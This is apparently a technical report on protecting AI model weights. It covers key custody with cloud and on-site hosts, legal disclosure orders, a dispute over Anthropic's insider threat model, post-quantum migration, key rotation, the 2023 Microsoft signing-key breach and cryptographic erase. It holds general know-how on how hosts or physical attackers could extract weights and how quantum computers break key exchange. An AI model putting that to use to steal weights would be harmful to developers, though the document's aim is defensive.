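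To recover, the developer has to deliver the 2 TB again, encrypted for a new enclave. The developer therefore has to keep an original somewhere else and choose a custody arrangement for it too. The best place is probably the developer's own premises, with a KEK in a dedicated HSM.

### Who can comply with a legal order

A government agency that wants the weights can get them most easily by serving an order on a company that can decrypt them without anyone else's help. If the cloud provider's KMS can use the key by itself, the provider can hand over the plaintext, and a secrecy order may prevent it from telling the developer. With an external key manager, the provider can hand over only ciphertext unless the developer's system answers its unwrap request. The logs and limits on that system therefore matter for legal as well as technical reasons.

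Storing the weights in another country doesn't necessarily protect them from disclosure. Entrepreneur's *Nvidia's Open Weight Letter Is More About AI Sovereignty Than Anything*, an opinion piece, cites the US CLOUD Act, under which a provider subject to American law may have to disclose data even if its servers are abroad. Fortanix, which sells key managers, claims that the ownership of its Dutch company prevents an American court from requesting encryption keys through the Act, but a developer should get independent legal advice before relying on this interpretation. Even if it is correct, a court could order a developer that is itself subject to American law to use its key.

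### How cloud providers hold other developers' models

A developer that rents virtual machines can usually choose among the arrangements above. It has less choice when the cloud provider runs the model and sells access through its own service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI services as examples.

According to AWS's *Data protection*, Amazon has one Model Deployment Account for each model developer in every region where Bedrock is available. The Bedrock team owns and operates these accounts. After a developer delivers a model, Bedrock deep-copies the developer's inference and training software into them. The developer has no access to the accounts, so it can't read customers' prompts and answers.

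This design protects customers from the developer, but the developer has to trust Amazon with the model. If Bedrock offered the example model in ten regions, Amazon would probably have at least ten 2 TB copies in accounts that the developer can't inspect. A user-forum answer, *is there any documentation on how aws bedrock can be hipaa eligible*, quotes AWS documentation that called the accounts where developers upload their models "escrow" accounts. Escrow normally means that a neutral third party holds something, but Amazon also runs the service.

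AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says Bedrock takes a "zero operator access" approach, with exceptions for some models. The statement appears in a passage about customers' inputs and outputs, so a developer shouldn't treat it as a promise about weights.

Google Cloud and Microsoft both rent out confidential virtual machines, which could keep a developer's weights hidden from the cloud provider's administrators. A developer can't tell from this, or from Amazon Bedrock's design, whether Vertex AI or Azure AI services run other companies' models in these machines, or who holds the keys. It has to settle both points in its contract with each provider.

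### Closed models in a customer's data centre

Some customers want to run a closed model on servers they control, for example because their data must stay on site. The developer then sends encrypted weights to the company that owns the hardware, which may want to copy the weights. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes how to divide the work when the model runs in a confidential virtual machine.

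| Party | Controls | Must not get |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The weights, the contents of the virtual machine and the conditions for releasing keys | Access to the customer's infrastructure, stored data or logs |
| Customer | Who may use the model, what data goes in and what the logs keep | Plaintext weights or model keys |
| Platform operator | The servers, firmware, network and storage | Plaintext weights, model keys or decrypted memory |
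| Key-release authority | The approved measurements, the verification policy and the KMS or HSM | Administrator rights on the servers, by default |

The companies can agree on signed files, measured builds, permitted network connections, logging rules and a key-release policy instead of reading all of each other's source code. NVIDIA says high-assurance deployments may still need source review, an outside audit or reproducible builds.

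Custody depends largely on who runs the key-release authority. A customer who runs it can approve a program that outputs the weights, so the developer should run it or appoint a company that both sides trust. This is difficult on an isolated network, like the classified one at Los Alamos that runs OpenAI's o3, because an outside key service can't reach the servers and the service has to be on site. The developer can supply it as a sealed HSM that accepts only signed policies, but the customer has physical control of the device.

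NVIDIA doesn't claim protection against physical attacks, side channels, vulnerable inference code or a compromised key-release administrator. The exclusion of physical attacks matters more on a customer's premises than in a cloud data centre, because a dishonest customer would own the building, employ the guards and have unlimited time with a server. The operator can also switch off the servers or block the network, which would interrupt the service without exposing the weights.

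For the most valuable models, the developer should assume that a determined customer could eventually extract the weights. It can limit the loss by delivering a smaller model or putting its own staff in charge of the server room.

### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard that lets a developer sign the conditions under which its weights may be decrypted on someone else's servers, according to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*. The first release is a preview for developers and includes a specification, a Python software kit and a public suite of 91 tests.

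A key broker enforces the conditions through attested key release, checking the processor's attestation and, if required, the GPU's. The developer can withdraw access later if the conditions change.

Withdrawing a key can't recall weights that a server has already decrypted. A replica that has loaded the example model can keep running for weeks with the weights in GPU memory, and a customer who has copied them out no longer needs a key. External key managers have the same limit. AWS notes that cached data keys keep working until the cache expires or the customer deactivates the resource. The developer could have the approved program stop and erase the weights unless it gets fresh permission every day. With an honest host, this shortens the time the weights stay in use after the key is withdrawn, but it does nothing about a copy outside the TEE.

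The 91 tests fall into four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10. They check the logic of the protocol against artificial certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of GPUs. The public demonstration runs the broker and the protected program in a single ordinary Python process, with invented evidence and a placeholder key. Passing all 91 shows that the reference code follows its own rules, but not that a particular server can keep the weights secret.

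OPAQUE says it also ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers at Azure and Google Cloud. It reports that two independent builds of the software kit matched in all 5,948 files. These results are better evidence than the public demonstration, but OPAQUE reported them itself. A developer with a model that spans 16 GPUs would have to repeat the test on the machines it plans to use.

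As Help Net Security notes, the manifest doesn't solve the problem of stolen attestation keys, and OPAQUE doesn't claim that it does. The manifest could still help if several hosts adopt it, because a developer could then write its conditions once instead of translating them into each provider's policy language. The manifest's security would depend on who runs the broker.

### The dispute over Anthropic and cloud staff

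The outside critic who challenged Anthropic's compliance on LessWrong also questioned who counts as a "sophisticated insider", a group that the company's ASL-3 standard excludes. Anthropic defines the term by access to systems that process weights, so the critic argued that it also covers data-centre managers and executives at Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They can reach the machines, although almost none of them has permission to access the weights.

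An Anthropic employee replied that they had understood the term to mean people with authorized access to the weights, and didn't know why the policy was worded differently. On this reading, the attackers Anthropic promises to withstand include cloud staff who have access to the servers but aren't authorized to access the weights. The employee believed that Anthropic was highly protected against such staff, but said that this wasn't their decision and that they didn't know all the details of how Anthropic had checked its partners' security.

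The critic considered this protection unlikely, and thought a mildly sophisticated team with unlimited access to a typical rack could obtain the weights in plaintext. The critic estimated that hundreds of people, or perhaps only tens, had both the opportunity and the motive.

Another participant defended Anthropic by pointing to Amazon's Nitro System, which is designed so that no Amazon employee can read customers' data. The security company NCC Group reviewed the system and found no gaps that would undermine this claim. The participant argued that someone who can enter a server room still can't get at the data on the machines. The critic answered that there is a long history of attacks by people with unlimited access to hardware, and read Anthropic's own paper with Pattern Labs as a sign that data centres don't yet meet the necessary standard.

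The evidence supports each side on a different kind of attack. NCC Group's review gives good reason to believe that an Amazon administrator can't simply log in and copy the weights, though it doesn't cover Google or Microsoft. It is much weaker evidence that the weights are safe from someone who opens a server, and the TEE attacks of 2025 needed less than $1,000 of equipment. However, the researchers who carried out those attacks could work undisturbed, while a technician in a guarded building would have to avoid cameras and colleagues. A senior executive who can order those colleagues to ignore the tampering is a more serious threat, and outsiders can't tell how well Anthropic's partners guard against this.

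Anthropic could make the disagreement about the definition easier to resolve by stating whether its threat model includes a partner's employee who has physical access but no permission to access the weights.

### Questions a custody contract must answer

A contract can't stop a host from copying weights, but it can require measures that make copying harder and settle in advance who does what in an emergency. The developer and the host should agree on at least these points:

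1. Who creates each KEK, in whose HSM, and who else has a copy?
2. Which people at each company could decrypt the weights without the other company, including by changing a policy?
3. Does "access" mean physical access to a server, a login, permission to use a key, or all of these?
4. Where may the host store ciphertext, and where may plaintext exist?
5. Who runs the key-release service, approves new programs and sets the minimum firmware version?
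6. Who may open a server, and who has to watch?
7. What will the host do if it receives a legal order for the weights, and how soon must it inform the developer where the law allows?
8. How long may keys stay in a cache, and how long may a replica run without fresh permission?
9. If the link to the key holder fails, who has to restore it, and who bears the cost of the outage?
10. Which security standard applies? The parties could name the 262 controls in RAND's SL3 plan, but would still have to fill in the details for keys.
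11. Who may inspect the host's systems and try to decrypt a test model without permission?
12. When the contract ends, how will the host show that it has stopped every replica and erased every copy?

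## Protecting recorded traffic and stored copies against quantum computers

An outsider who taps the cable between two sites isn't bound by a custody contract. If they can't decrypt the traffic today, they can record it and wait until a quantum computer can break the key exchange, a strategy called "harvest now, decrypt later". A recording of the example model takes up 2 TB, so storing it for ten years costs very little.

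### What a quantum computer can break

RSA, the oldest widely used public-key method, is secure only as long as nobody can factor a very large number. In 1994 Peter Shor published a quantum algorithm that does this by finding how often a sequence repeats. To factor 15, for example, take the powers of 7 and keep only the remainders after dividing by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1, repeating every four steps. Halfway through the cycle the remainder is 4, and the numbers on either side of it, 3 and 5, are the factors of 15. RSA-2048 uses a number with 617 digits. An ordinary computer can't find how often the sequence repeats for a number that long, but a large quantum computer could. A variant of Shor's algorithm breaks elliptic-curve key exchange, which most TLS connections have long relied on.

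AES has no such repeating pattern. The best general quantum attack on it is Grover's algorithm, which searches n keys in about √n steps, so searching the 2²⁵⁶ possible keys of AES-256 would take about 2¹²⁸ steps. At one microsecond per step, that is about 10²⁵ years, and a real step would take much longer because it includes a complete AES encryption. Even AES-128 would take one such machine roughly half a million years to break. Using 100 machines makes the search only ten times faster.

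AES-256 therefore remains adequate unless someone finds a flaw in AES itself. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports an improved attack on a version of AES with fewer rounds than the standard, but the attack doesn't affect any system in use.

### Which parts of the system are exposed

| Part | Usual protection | Once a large quantum computer exists |
|---|---|---|
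| Stored shards | AES-256 under random DEKs | Safe |
| DEKs wrapped under an AES KEK | AES key wrap | Safe |
| DEKs wrapped under an RSA public key | RSA | Readable to anyone who copied them |
| A KEK on its way to a provider's KMS | Often RSA, inside TLS | Readable in a recording, along with every DEK under that KEK |
| Recorded TLS or IPsec sessions | Elliptic-curve key exchange, then AES | Readable |
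| DEKs sent to a TEE during key release | The TEE's public key, inside TLS | Readable if both layers use RSA or elliptic curves |
| Smartcard shares of the root key | Shamir's scheme | Safe |
| Signatures on weights, firmware and attestations | RSA or elliptic curves | Attackers can forge new ones |

The KMS's reply, which contains up to 32 kB of DEKs, is the most valuable traffic for an attacker to record and among the smallest. Encrypting the files at their source doesn't help if these keys are sent over a connection whose key exchange a quantum computer can break.

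The type of key also affects how much one run of Shor's algorithm reveals. A TLS session normally uses a fresh elliptic-curve key, so the attacker has to break each session separately. But the attacker needs only two sessions to recover the whole model, one from each node of a replica. An RSA key that wraps DEKs may stay in use for years, and breaking it once exposes every DEK ever wrapped under it.

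### How large a machine would have to be

Quantum computers make frequent errors, so they combine many physical qubits, the basic hardware units, into one logical qubit reliable enough for a long calculation. In 2019, Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking RSA-2048 would take 20 million physical qubits and eight hours. In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers*, Gidney (2025) estimates that it would take fewer than a million physical qubits and less than a week. Both estimates assume the same hardware, with an error rate of 0.1 percent per operation, so the reduction in qubits comes entirely from better algorithms and error correction.

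Elliptic curves take fewer operations to break. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, estimate that a quantum computer with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could break a 256-bit curve in minutes. They studied Bitcoin's curve, but TLS commonly uses curves of the same size, which should take similar resources to break. They withheld their circuits to avoid helping attackers, but published a cryptographic proof that the circuits exist. Three months later, an independent team openly published a construction that needs similar resources for the main step, according to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026).

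Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026) give the lowest detailed estimate in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*. Most of them work for Alice & Bob, which develops cat qubits, a type of qubit designed to suppress one of the two main kinds of error.

| Estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | Under a week |
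| Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026 | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.14 days |
| Babbush and colleagues, 2026 | 256-bit curve | Under 500,000 | Minutes |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026 | 256-bit curve | About 30,000 | About an hour |

The cat-qubit figures assume that a qubit goes about 100 years between bit flips, one kind of error. Nobody has come close to this. If bit flips happened about once an hour, the RSA attack would need around 45,000 qubits. *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (2026) cites two other designs, one with 100,000 qubits for RSA-2048 and one that uses as few as 10,000 atoms as qubits. These numbers aren't directly comparable with Gidney's because they depend on different hardware.

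AI has begun to speed up this research. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis*, used a large language model to search for better circuits. A Toffoli gate is one of the most resource-intensive operations in such a calculation. Their circuit needs 0.98 billion Toffoli gates, compared with 6.4 billion in Gidney's main design, but it uses 2,433 logical qubits instead of 1,435. They don't estimate how many physical qubits it would need.

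No existing machine is close to any of these designs. *Quantum Horizon* (2026) puts mid-2026 hardware at about 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits, and the most logical qubits anyone has demonstrated at roughly 100. Babbush and colleagues' attack needs at least 400 times as many physical qubits, which must work together through 70 to 90 million Toffoli gates.

### The deadlines

Governments and large providers have set their deadlines without waiting for such a machine. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports the NSA's rule for new purchases. *Trump Issues Executive Order to Fast-Track Post-Quantum Migration* (Infosecurity Magazine) and *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* (MeriTalk) cover the rest of the US government. *Google targets 2029 for post-quantum cyber readiness* (Computer Weekly) gives the NIST dates, *Anthropic's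 findings leave digital identity's post-quantum transition on track* (Biometric Update) gives the British dates, and *Google Cloud Targets 2027 for First Major Post-Quantum Security Milestone* (Infosecurity Magazine) gives the providers' dates.

| Who set it | What it covers | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | New purchases for US national security systems | From 1 January 2027 |
| US president | Federal high-value assets and high-impact systems | Key exchange by the end of 2030, signatures by the end of 2031 |
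| White House budget office | Remaining federal systems | 2035, depending on risk and available products |
| NIST | RSA-2048 signatures and other algorithms of similar strength | Discouraged from 2030, banned by 2035 under a proposal |
| UK National Cyber Security Centre | British organisations | Plan by 2028, priority systems by 2031, everything by 2035 |
| Google Cloud | Its own services | Recorded traffic by the end of 2027, signatures and key management by the end of 2028 |
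| Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare | Their own systems | 2029 |

Otto describes 2030 as the deadline for the whole federal transition, but the more detailed accounts limit it to the most important systems. None of these dates binds a private AI developer directly. A developer that supplies models for classified networks, as OpenAI does at Los Alamos, should expect the NSA's rule to appear in its contracts.

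### Mosca's inequality for model weights

Michele Mosca, a Canadian cryptography researcher, proposed a simple test for deciding when to start. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the number of years the migration will take, and z the number of years until a machine can break the old encryption. The organisation should act now if

x + y > z.

The reason is that the last recording under the old encryption happens after y years and still has to stay secret for another x.

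The case for low urgency is that model weights lose their commercial value quickly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models trail closed ones by about four months. Once anyone can download an equally capable model, few people would pay for a quantum computer to decrypt the old one. Rounding four months up generously gives x = 1. If the migration takes three years and the machine arrives in December 2035, nine years from now, then

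1 + 3 = 4 < 9,

and the developer has five years to spare.

The case for high urgency concerns what else the weights contain. A model may be able to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and it may have memorised private training data such as medical records. If the weights must stay secret for 15 years, then

15 + 3 = 18 > 9.

In this case, even an immediate migration would be too late to protect some traffic, because anything recorded today will still be sensitive when there is a quantum computer that can decrypt it. Each month of delay adds to the recorded traffic that could be decrypted later.

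Epoch AI's figure weakens part of this second argument. If an open model can soon do the same dangerous things, keeping the old weights secret prevents little harm. But developers of open models may remove dangerous knowledge before release, so an open model that matches a closed one on general tests may not match it on weapons. Private data is the stronger reason for a long x, because a patient's records don't become less private when a better model comes out. Old weights can also help an attacker study a newer model that the developer built from them.

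The low-urgency result also depends on the late date for the machine. According to Infosecurity Magazine's article on Google Cloud, Google warned in March 2026 that one could arrive as early as 2029. That makes z = 3, and even the purely commercial case fails:

| Reason for secrecy | Machine in 2035 | Machine in 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial value, x = 1 | 4 < 9, can wait | 4 > 3, act now |
| Dangerous capabilities or private data, x = 15 | 18 > 9, act now | 18 > 3, act now |

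The developer can't change x or z, but it can shorten y for the parts that matter most. If moving only the links that carry weights and keys takes six months, the commercial case passes again even with a machine in 2029, because 1 + 0.5 < 3. This first step is also cheap, so the developer can take it without first settling the argument about x.

### How ML-KEM replaces the old key exchange

ML-KEM is the main replacement for RSA and elliptic curves in key exchange. NIST published it in August 2024 together with two signature standards, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, as FedScoop's *NIST releases three encryption standards to prepare for future quantum attacks* reported. A node and a KMS use it as follows:

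1. The node generates a key pair and sends the public key.
2. The KMS uses the public key to create a random 32-byte secret and a ciphertext that contains it, and sends the ciphertext.
3. The node recovers the secret with its private key, and both sides derive an AES key from it.

The public key is essentially a matrix A and a vector b = Av + e, where v is the secret and e is a set of small random errors. Anyone could find v with school algebra if there were no errors, but nobody knows an efficient way to find it when they are included, even with a quantum computer. Cryptographers describe this as a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

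In a hybrid exchange, the two sides run ML-KEM and an elliptic-curve exchange together and derive the AES key from both secrets. An attacker has to break both exchanges, which protects the session if someone finds a flaw in ML-KEM that an ordinary computer can exploit.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum attack on lattice problems that unreleased Claude models had found. According to its statement, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026), the method beats earlier attacks only for keys much larger than those in use. At the sizes in use, it is far slower than attacks that were already impractical. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) cites three reviewers, who said that the attack would require a machine with more atoms than the observable universe contains.

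Anthropic still has less long-term confidence in structured lattices, which ML-KEM uses. A group of outside cryptographers recommends continuing the migration because the existing systems are much easier for a quantum computer to break. Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* reports that the group also advises using hybrids and the highest security level each application can support.

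A hybrid key exchange wouldn't protect against an attacker who had both a quantum computer, which would break the elliptic-curve half, and a practical attack on lattices, which would break the other half. For a few fixed links between its own sites, a developer can add a random 32-byte key that a courier delivers to both ends. TLS 1.3 and IPsec can both mix such a key into the exchange. Recorded traffic then stays unreadable as long as the delivered key stays secret, even if both public-key methods are broken.

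### The cost beside a 2 TB transfer

ML-KEM comes in three sizes. In bytes, they compare with X25519, the usual elliptic-curve exchange, as follows.

| Method | Public key | Reply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X25519 | 32 | 32 | 64 |
| ML-KEM-512 | 800 | 768 | 1,568 |
| ML-KEM-768 | 1,184 | 1,088 | 2,272 |
| ML-KEM-1024 | 1,568 | 1,568 | 3,136 |

Patton and Schwabe (2025), in *Prepping for post-quantum*, describe the extra data as the one major drawback of lattice methods, which are often as fast as elliptic curves in processor time. They are concerned with websites, where many connections carry little data. For model weights, the extra data is negligible. The 2,272 bytes exchanged in ML-KEM-768 are about a billionth of a 2 TB transfer. On a line of one gigabit per second, they take 18 microseconds, while the weights take four and a half hours. If all 400 nodes of the example fleet connect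 to the KMS at once, the exchanges add up to less than 1 MB. Saving bytes is therefore no reason for a developer to choose a smaller size than ML-KEM-1024.

Compatibility is more likely to cause trouble. The first message of a hybrid exchange is usually too large for one network packet, and some older firewalls and load balancers reject messages split across two. Engineers should test the whole route before making the new exchange mandatory.

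### The order of migration

The developer should start with an inventory of every place where RSA or elliptic curves protect weights, keys or software. Besides TLS connections, this includes links between sites, transfers of KEKs to a cloud provider, backups that travel between HSMs, and the session keys that a TEE and a GPU agree on. For each entry, the developer should note what a recording would reveal, how long that must stay secret, and who can replace the algorithm. In its December 2026 advisory, the NSA also tells organisations to flag equipment they can't update.

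The next step is hybrid key exchange on the links that carry weights and keys, starting with the KMS. Software often supports both the old and new exchanges and falls back to the old one without warning if the other side doesn't offer ML-KEM. The developer controls both ends of these links, so it can disable the fallback. An auditor can check which exchange was used by recording the start of a model load, because the name of the chosen exchange is sent in plaintext in TLS 1.3.

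The third step is to change the key release itself, so that the DEKs stay protected even if a proxy ends the TLS connection. The TEE sends an ML-KEM public key p instead of an RSA or elliptic-curve one. ML-KEM creates its own random secret and can't encrypt a DEK directly, so the KMS needs two operations:

(c, s) = Encapsulate(p), E = Wrap(s, D).

It sends c and E, and the TEE recovers s from c and unwraps the DEK. One c covers all 1,000 DEKs, so it adds only 1 to 2 kB to the reply. The larger public key isn't a problem for the attestation, which contains only a hash of it. At the same time, the developer should have the HSM unwrap any stored DEKs still wrapped under RSA and rewrap them under an AES KEK. Rewrapping doesn't protect copies that an attacker already has.

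Developers can replace signatures last because nobody can forge one until a capable quantum computer exists. They lose nothing by replacing them even the day before, but changing key exchange late leaves years of recorded traffic exposed. Google seems to disagree with this order. Help Net Security's *Google races to secure encryption before quantum threats arrive* (2026) reports that the company now prioritizes authentication and advises other engineering teams to do the same. But Google Cloud still plans to deal with recorded traffic a year before it finishes its work on signatures, so the disagreement is smaller than it seems.

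Google's advice applies most clearly to hardware. An HSM, drive or accelerator often checks its firmware against a public key that the manufacturer fixed permanently in the chip. A device bought in 2027 may still be in use in 2035, so the developer should ask for post-quantum firmware signatures in new contracts now. Attestation keys need the same change. With a quantum computer, an attacker could calculate a processor's private attestation key from its public certificate and forge attestations, as in the TEE.fail attack but without physical access to a server. Android 17 moves its attestation and boot checks to post-quantum methods, but server processor makers have to do this for their own chips.

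SLH-DSA is a good choice for signing weight files. It relies on hash functions, so the new lattice attack doesn't affect it. Its signatures are about 8 to 50 kB and slow to produce, but the developer needs only one per release.

### Support in KMSs and HSMs

Infosecurity Magazine reports that Google Cloud's KMS already supports ML-KEM, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for general use, and that the company's public interfaces offer hybrid key exchange. Its load balancers offer it too, but at first only to customers who turn it on. Quantum-safe private connections between a customer's site and the cloud are due in 2026 and 2027, and a quantum-safe version of the cloud HSM is due in 2028. Until then, a post-quantum key in the KMS may not have the same hardware protection as an AES key.

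Developers with other providers or their own HSMs have to check each function separately. An HSM that only wraps DEKs under AES-256 KEKs needs no new algorithm for wrapping, but it needs post-quantum support for its other functions, such as network connections, login certificates, key transfers to other HSMs and firmware verification. A supplier may offer ML-KEM in new firmware before the FIPS certificate covers it. Developers that serve federal agencies may then have to wait for the certificate, and the 19 months it took for OpenSSL 3.5 is a realistic guide to the delay.

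## Rotating, revoking, recovering and auditing keys

Engineers use "rotation" to refer to three operations. One is moving stored DEKs from an RSA key to an AES KEK, as the quantum migration requires. A developer who picks the wrong operation after a leak may leave the weights exposed.

### New keys, rewrapped keys and re-encrypted data

Creating a new KEK for future checkpoints takes the least work, and existing checkpoints stay under the old one. In rewrapping, the HSM unwraps each existing DEK with the old KEK and wraps it again with the new one. In re-encryption, a machine decrypts every shard, encrypts it under a new DEK and writes it back to storage. For one 14 TB checkpoint with 1,000 shards, the three operations compare as follows.

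| Operation | Work | Time |
|---|---|---|
| New KEK | One HSM command | Under a second |
| Rewrapping | 1,000 unwraps and 1,000 wraps, which replace 40 kB of wrapped keys | 2 seconds at 1,000 operations per second |
| Re-encryption | The same number of unwraps and wraps, plus reading and writing 14 TB | About 5 minutes at 50 GB per second, with 20 cores |

Even re-encrypting all 20 saved checkpoints would take only about an hour and a half at that speed, but finding every copy is harder. The developer also needs storage for both versions until the new one passes its checks, and has to re-sign any ciphertext hashes. Provider-encrypted network disks take more manual work. AWS describes copying a snapshot under the new key, attaching a new volume to a new machine and retiring the old one.

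What each operation achieves after a leak depends on what the attacker has already copied.

| What the attacker has | New KEK | Rewrapping | Re-encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old KEK only | Protects future checkpoints | Also protects existing ones, once no old wrapped DEKs remain | Not needed |
| The old KEK and the wrapped DEKs | Protects future checkpoints | Adds nothing | Also protects existing ones, once no old ciphertext remains |
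| The old KEK, the wrapped DEKs and the ciphertext | Protects future checkpoints | Adds nothing | Adds nothing |

In the last case the attacker has the model, and no operation on the developer's copies can change that.

Cloud providers often use "rotation" to mean only the first operation. AWS's *Rotate Amazon KMS keys* warns that rotating a KMS key doesn't re-encrypt any data, replace the DEKs or help if a DEK has leaked. AWS also keeps all the old versions of a key it generated until the customer deletes the whole key. An account with permission to use the key can still unwrap both old and new DEKs, so if a credential is stolen, the developer should revoke it. If the KEK itself may have leaked, the developer should create a separate KMS key, rewrap the DEKs under it and delete the old key.

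AWS sees little cryptographic reason to rotate KEKs routinely, because they encrypt so little data that they almost never reach their safe usage limit, though it notes that a contract or regulation may require rotation. Yearly rotation is still worthwhile for model weights because it limits how many checkpoints depend on one KEK and gives staff practice in case they have to rotate keys in an emergency.

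### How a key from 2016 still worked in 2023

Microsoft let its key rotation lapse before the intrusion described in the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The US government set up the board to investigate major incidents. Microsoft had created a signing key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021, but the key still worked in May and June 2023, when the hacking group Storm-0558 used a stolen copy to read the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

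Microsoft's login system for businesses rotated its signing keys automatically, but the older consumer system relied on staff to do it by hand. In 2021, after a major cloud outage linked to manual rotation, Microsoft stopped rotating the consumer keys altogether. It had no alarm for old keys, so nothing alerted staff that the 2016 key was still valid.

The key should have worked only for consumer accounts. But Microsoft published the valid keys for its consumer and enterprise systems in one list without properly updating the software that checked them, and its mail service accepted the consumer key for business and government accounts too. A developer who separates KEKs by purpose could make the same mistake if the KMS doesn't enforce the separation.

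Nobody outside the group knows how it got the key. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, including theft by an insider and an attack with a quantum computer. Its leading hypothesis is that the key leaked from the isolated signing environment into an engineering environment, but the Cyber Safety Review Board found no evidence for this, and Microsoft lacked the logs to settle the question. The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion, through an alert its staff had written for a mailbox log that Microsoft sold only with a premium licence.

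A signing key is easier to retire than a KEK. Once every server rejects the old signing key, a thief can't use it to log in. A KEK has to keep working until the developer has rewrapped all of its DEKs with a new KEK, and a stolen copy of the old KEK stays useful for as long as the old wrapped DEKs and their ciphertext exist anywhere. The inventory should therefore list two dates for each KEK, one for when it stops wrapping DEKs and a later one for when it stops unwrapping them, with an alarm if either date passes without the change being made.

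Revoking the key also helped investigators, because Microsoft's own systems no longer signed anything with it and every new signature had to come from the attackers. A developer can detect misuse in a similar way by disabling a KEK after rewrapping its DEKs but continuing to log requests for it. Any later unwrap request comes from either a forgotten job or someone with an old copy of the wrapped DEKs.

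Microsoft has since changed much of this. According to its report *Securing our future* (2025), the signing keys of both login systems are now in HSMs and rotate automatically. Microsoft has also moved the consumer signing service into confidential virtual machines, along with about 95 percent of the business system's signing machines by November 2025. Its standard for security logs now requires keeping them for at least two years. These are Microsoft's own figures, and because the company doesn't know how the thief got in, it can't be sure that these changes fix the weakness the thief used.

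### Losing the keys and the model with them

Microsoft had reason to fear rotation, since a mistake with a signing key can lock out customers until someone fixes the mistake. Losing the last copy of a KEK is worse, because the developer can no longer decrypt the 14 TB of ciphertext in each checkpoint and loses a model that may have cost tens of millions of dollars to train.

To restore an old checkpoint, the developer needs the ciphertext, the wrapped DEKs, the wrapped KEK, the root key and an HSM that accepts the custodians' smartcards. The wrapped KEK is easy to forget because it may exist only in the HSM's or KMS's database. It is a few dozen bytes long and unreadable without the root key, so the developer can keep copies in ordinary storage at several sites.

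The developer needs to store the smartcards at three or more sites. If any three of five cards can restore the root key, splitting them between two sites puts at least three at one site. A fire there would leave too few cards to restore the key, and a burglar there who also had the PINs could restore it. With two cards at each of two sites and one at a third, a fire at any one site leaves at least three cards, and a burglar at any one site gets at most two.

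In a cloud KMS, the developer can keep replicas of a key in several regions. If one region's KMS fails, nodes can then unwrap their DEKs in another, provided someone has configured and tested the switch. For keys that AWS generated, AWS gives each replica all the earlier versions and doesn't encrypt anything with a new version until every replica has it.

Imported keys are riskier. Amazon doesn't copy them between regions, so the developer has to import the same key into each region. The developer can also set an expiry date on imported key material, and the whole KMS key stops working as soon as any version of its material expires or is deleted. A forgotten expiry date could block access to every checkpoint encrypted under that key, so the developer should import keys without one and keep a copy in its own HSM.

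The developer can't rely on these backups until someone has tested them. At least once a year, people who didn't set up the system should restore the root key on a spare HSM, load a wrapped KEK, unwrap a DEK and decrypt a shard. The shard should come from the oldest checkpoint the developer intends to keep, since that checkpoint depends on the oldest file format and the most superseded keys. The testers should use only the backups and the written instructions, without access to the production KMS. Afterwards, they should erase the spare HSM and record how long each step took and what went wrong.

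### Deleting weights by destroying their keys

A developer can also deliberately make weights unreadable by destroying every copy of their key, which is called cryptographic erase. The current American guidance is NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (SP 800-88 Revision 2), which replaced the 2014 edition in September 2025. It now refers readers to outside standards for most other ways of erasing data, but it expanded its own guidance on cryptographic erase, including how to wipe the keys and when a key managed outside the storage device may be acceptable.

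NIST's draft from two months earlier explains why the method matters for cloud storage. The owner of the data can't reach the physical drives, so destroying the key may be the only workable way to make the data unrecoverable.

For model weights, cryptographic erase works only under these conditions:

- The developer encrypted every copy. Destroying a key does nothing to a plaintext file on an evaluation server.
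- No copy of the key survives in an HSM backup, a replica in another region, a cache or a thief's hands. If two sites share the same ciphertext, the second site's KEK can unwrap the same DEKs, so it has to go too.
- The encryption will stay secure for as long as the weights must stay secret. An old copy of the DEKs wrapped under RSA fails this condition.
- The key protects nothing that the developer wants to keep.

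If the developer wants to delete one of 20 checkpoints under the same KEK, deleting that checkpoint's wrapped DEKs isn't enough, because a backup may still contain them. Destroying the KEK would make the other 19 checkpoints unreadable too. The developer can instead rewrap those 19 checkpoints' 19,000 DEKs under a new KEK, which takes 38 seconds at 1,000 operations per second, update their backups, and then destroy the old KEK. It is simpler to give any checkpoint that needs its own deletion date its own KEK from the start.

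Cryptographic erase conflicts with backing up keys. Copies of the wrapped KEK at several sites protect against loss, but anyone who can use the root key could recover the deleted weights with one forgotten copy. The developer should keep these copies at a short, fixed list of sites and check off each one when destroying the key.

Before destroying a KEK, the developer should disable it for a month or so and see what stops working. If a job fails during that time, the developer can re-enable the key, but a failure after deletion is permanent. A quorum must then approve the deletion.

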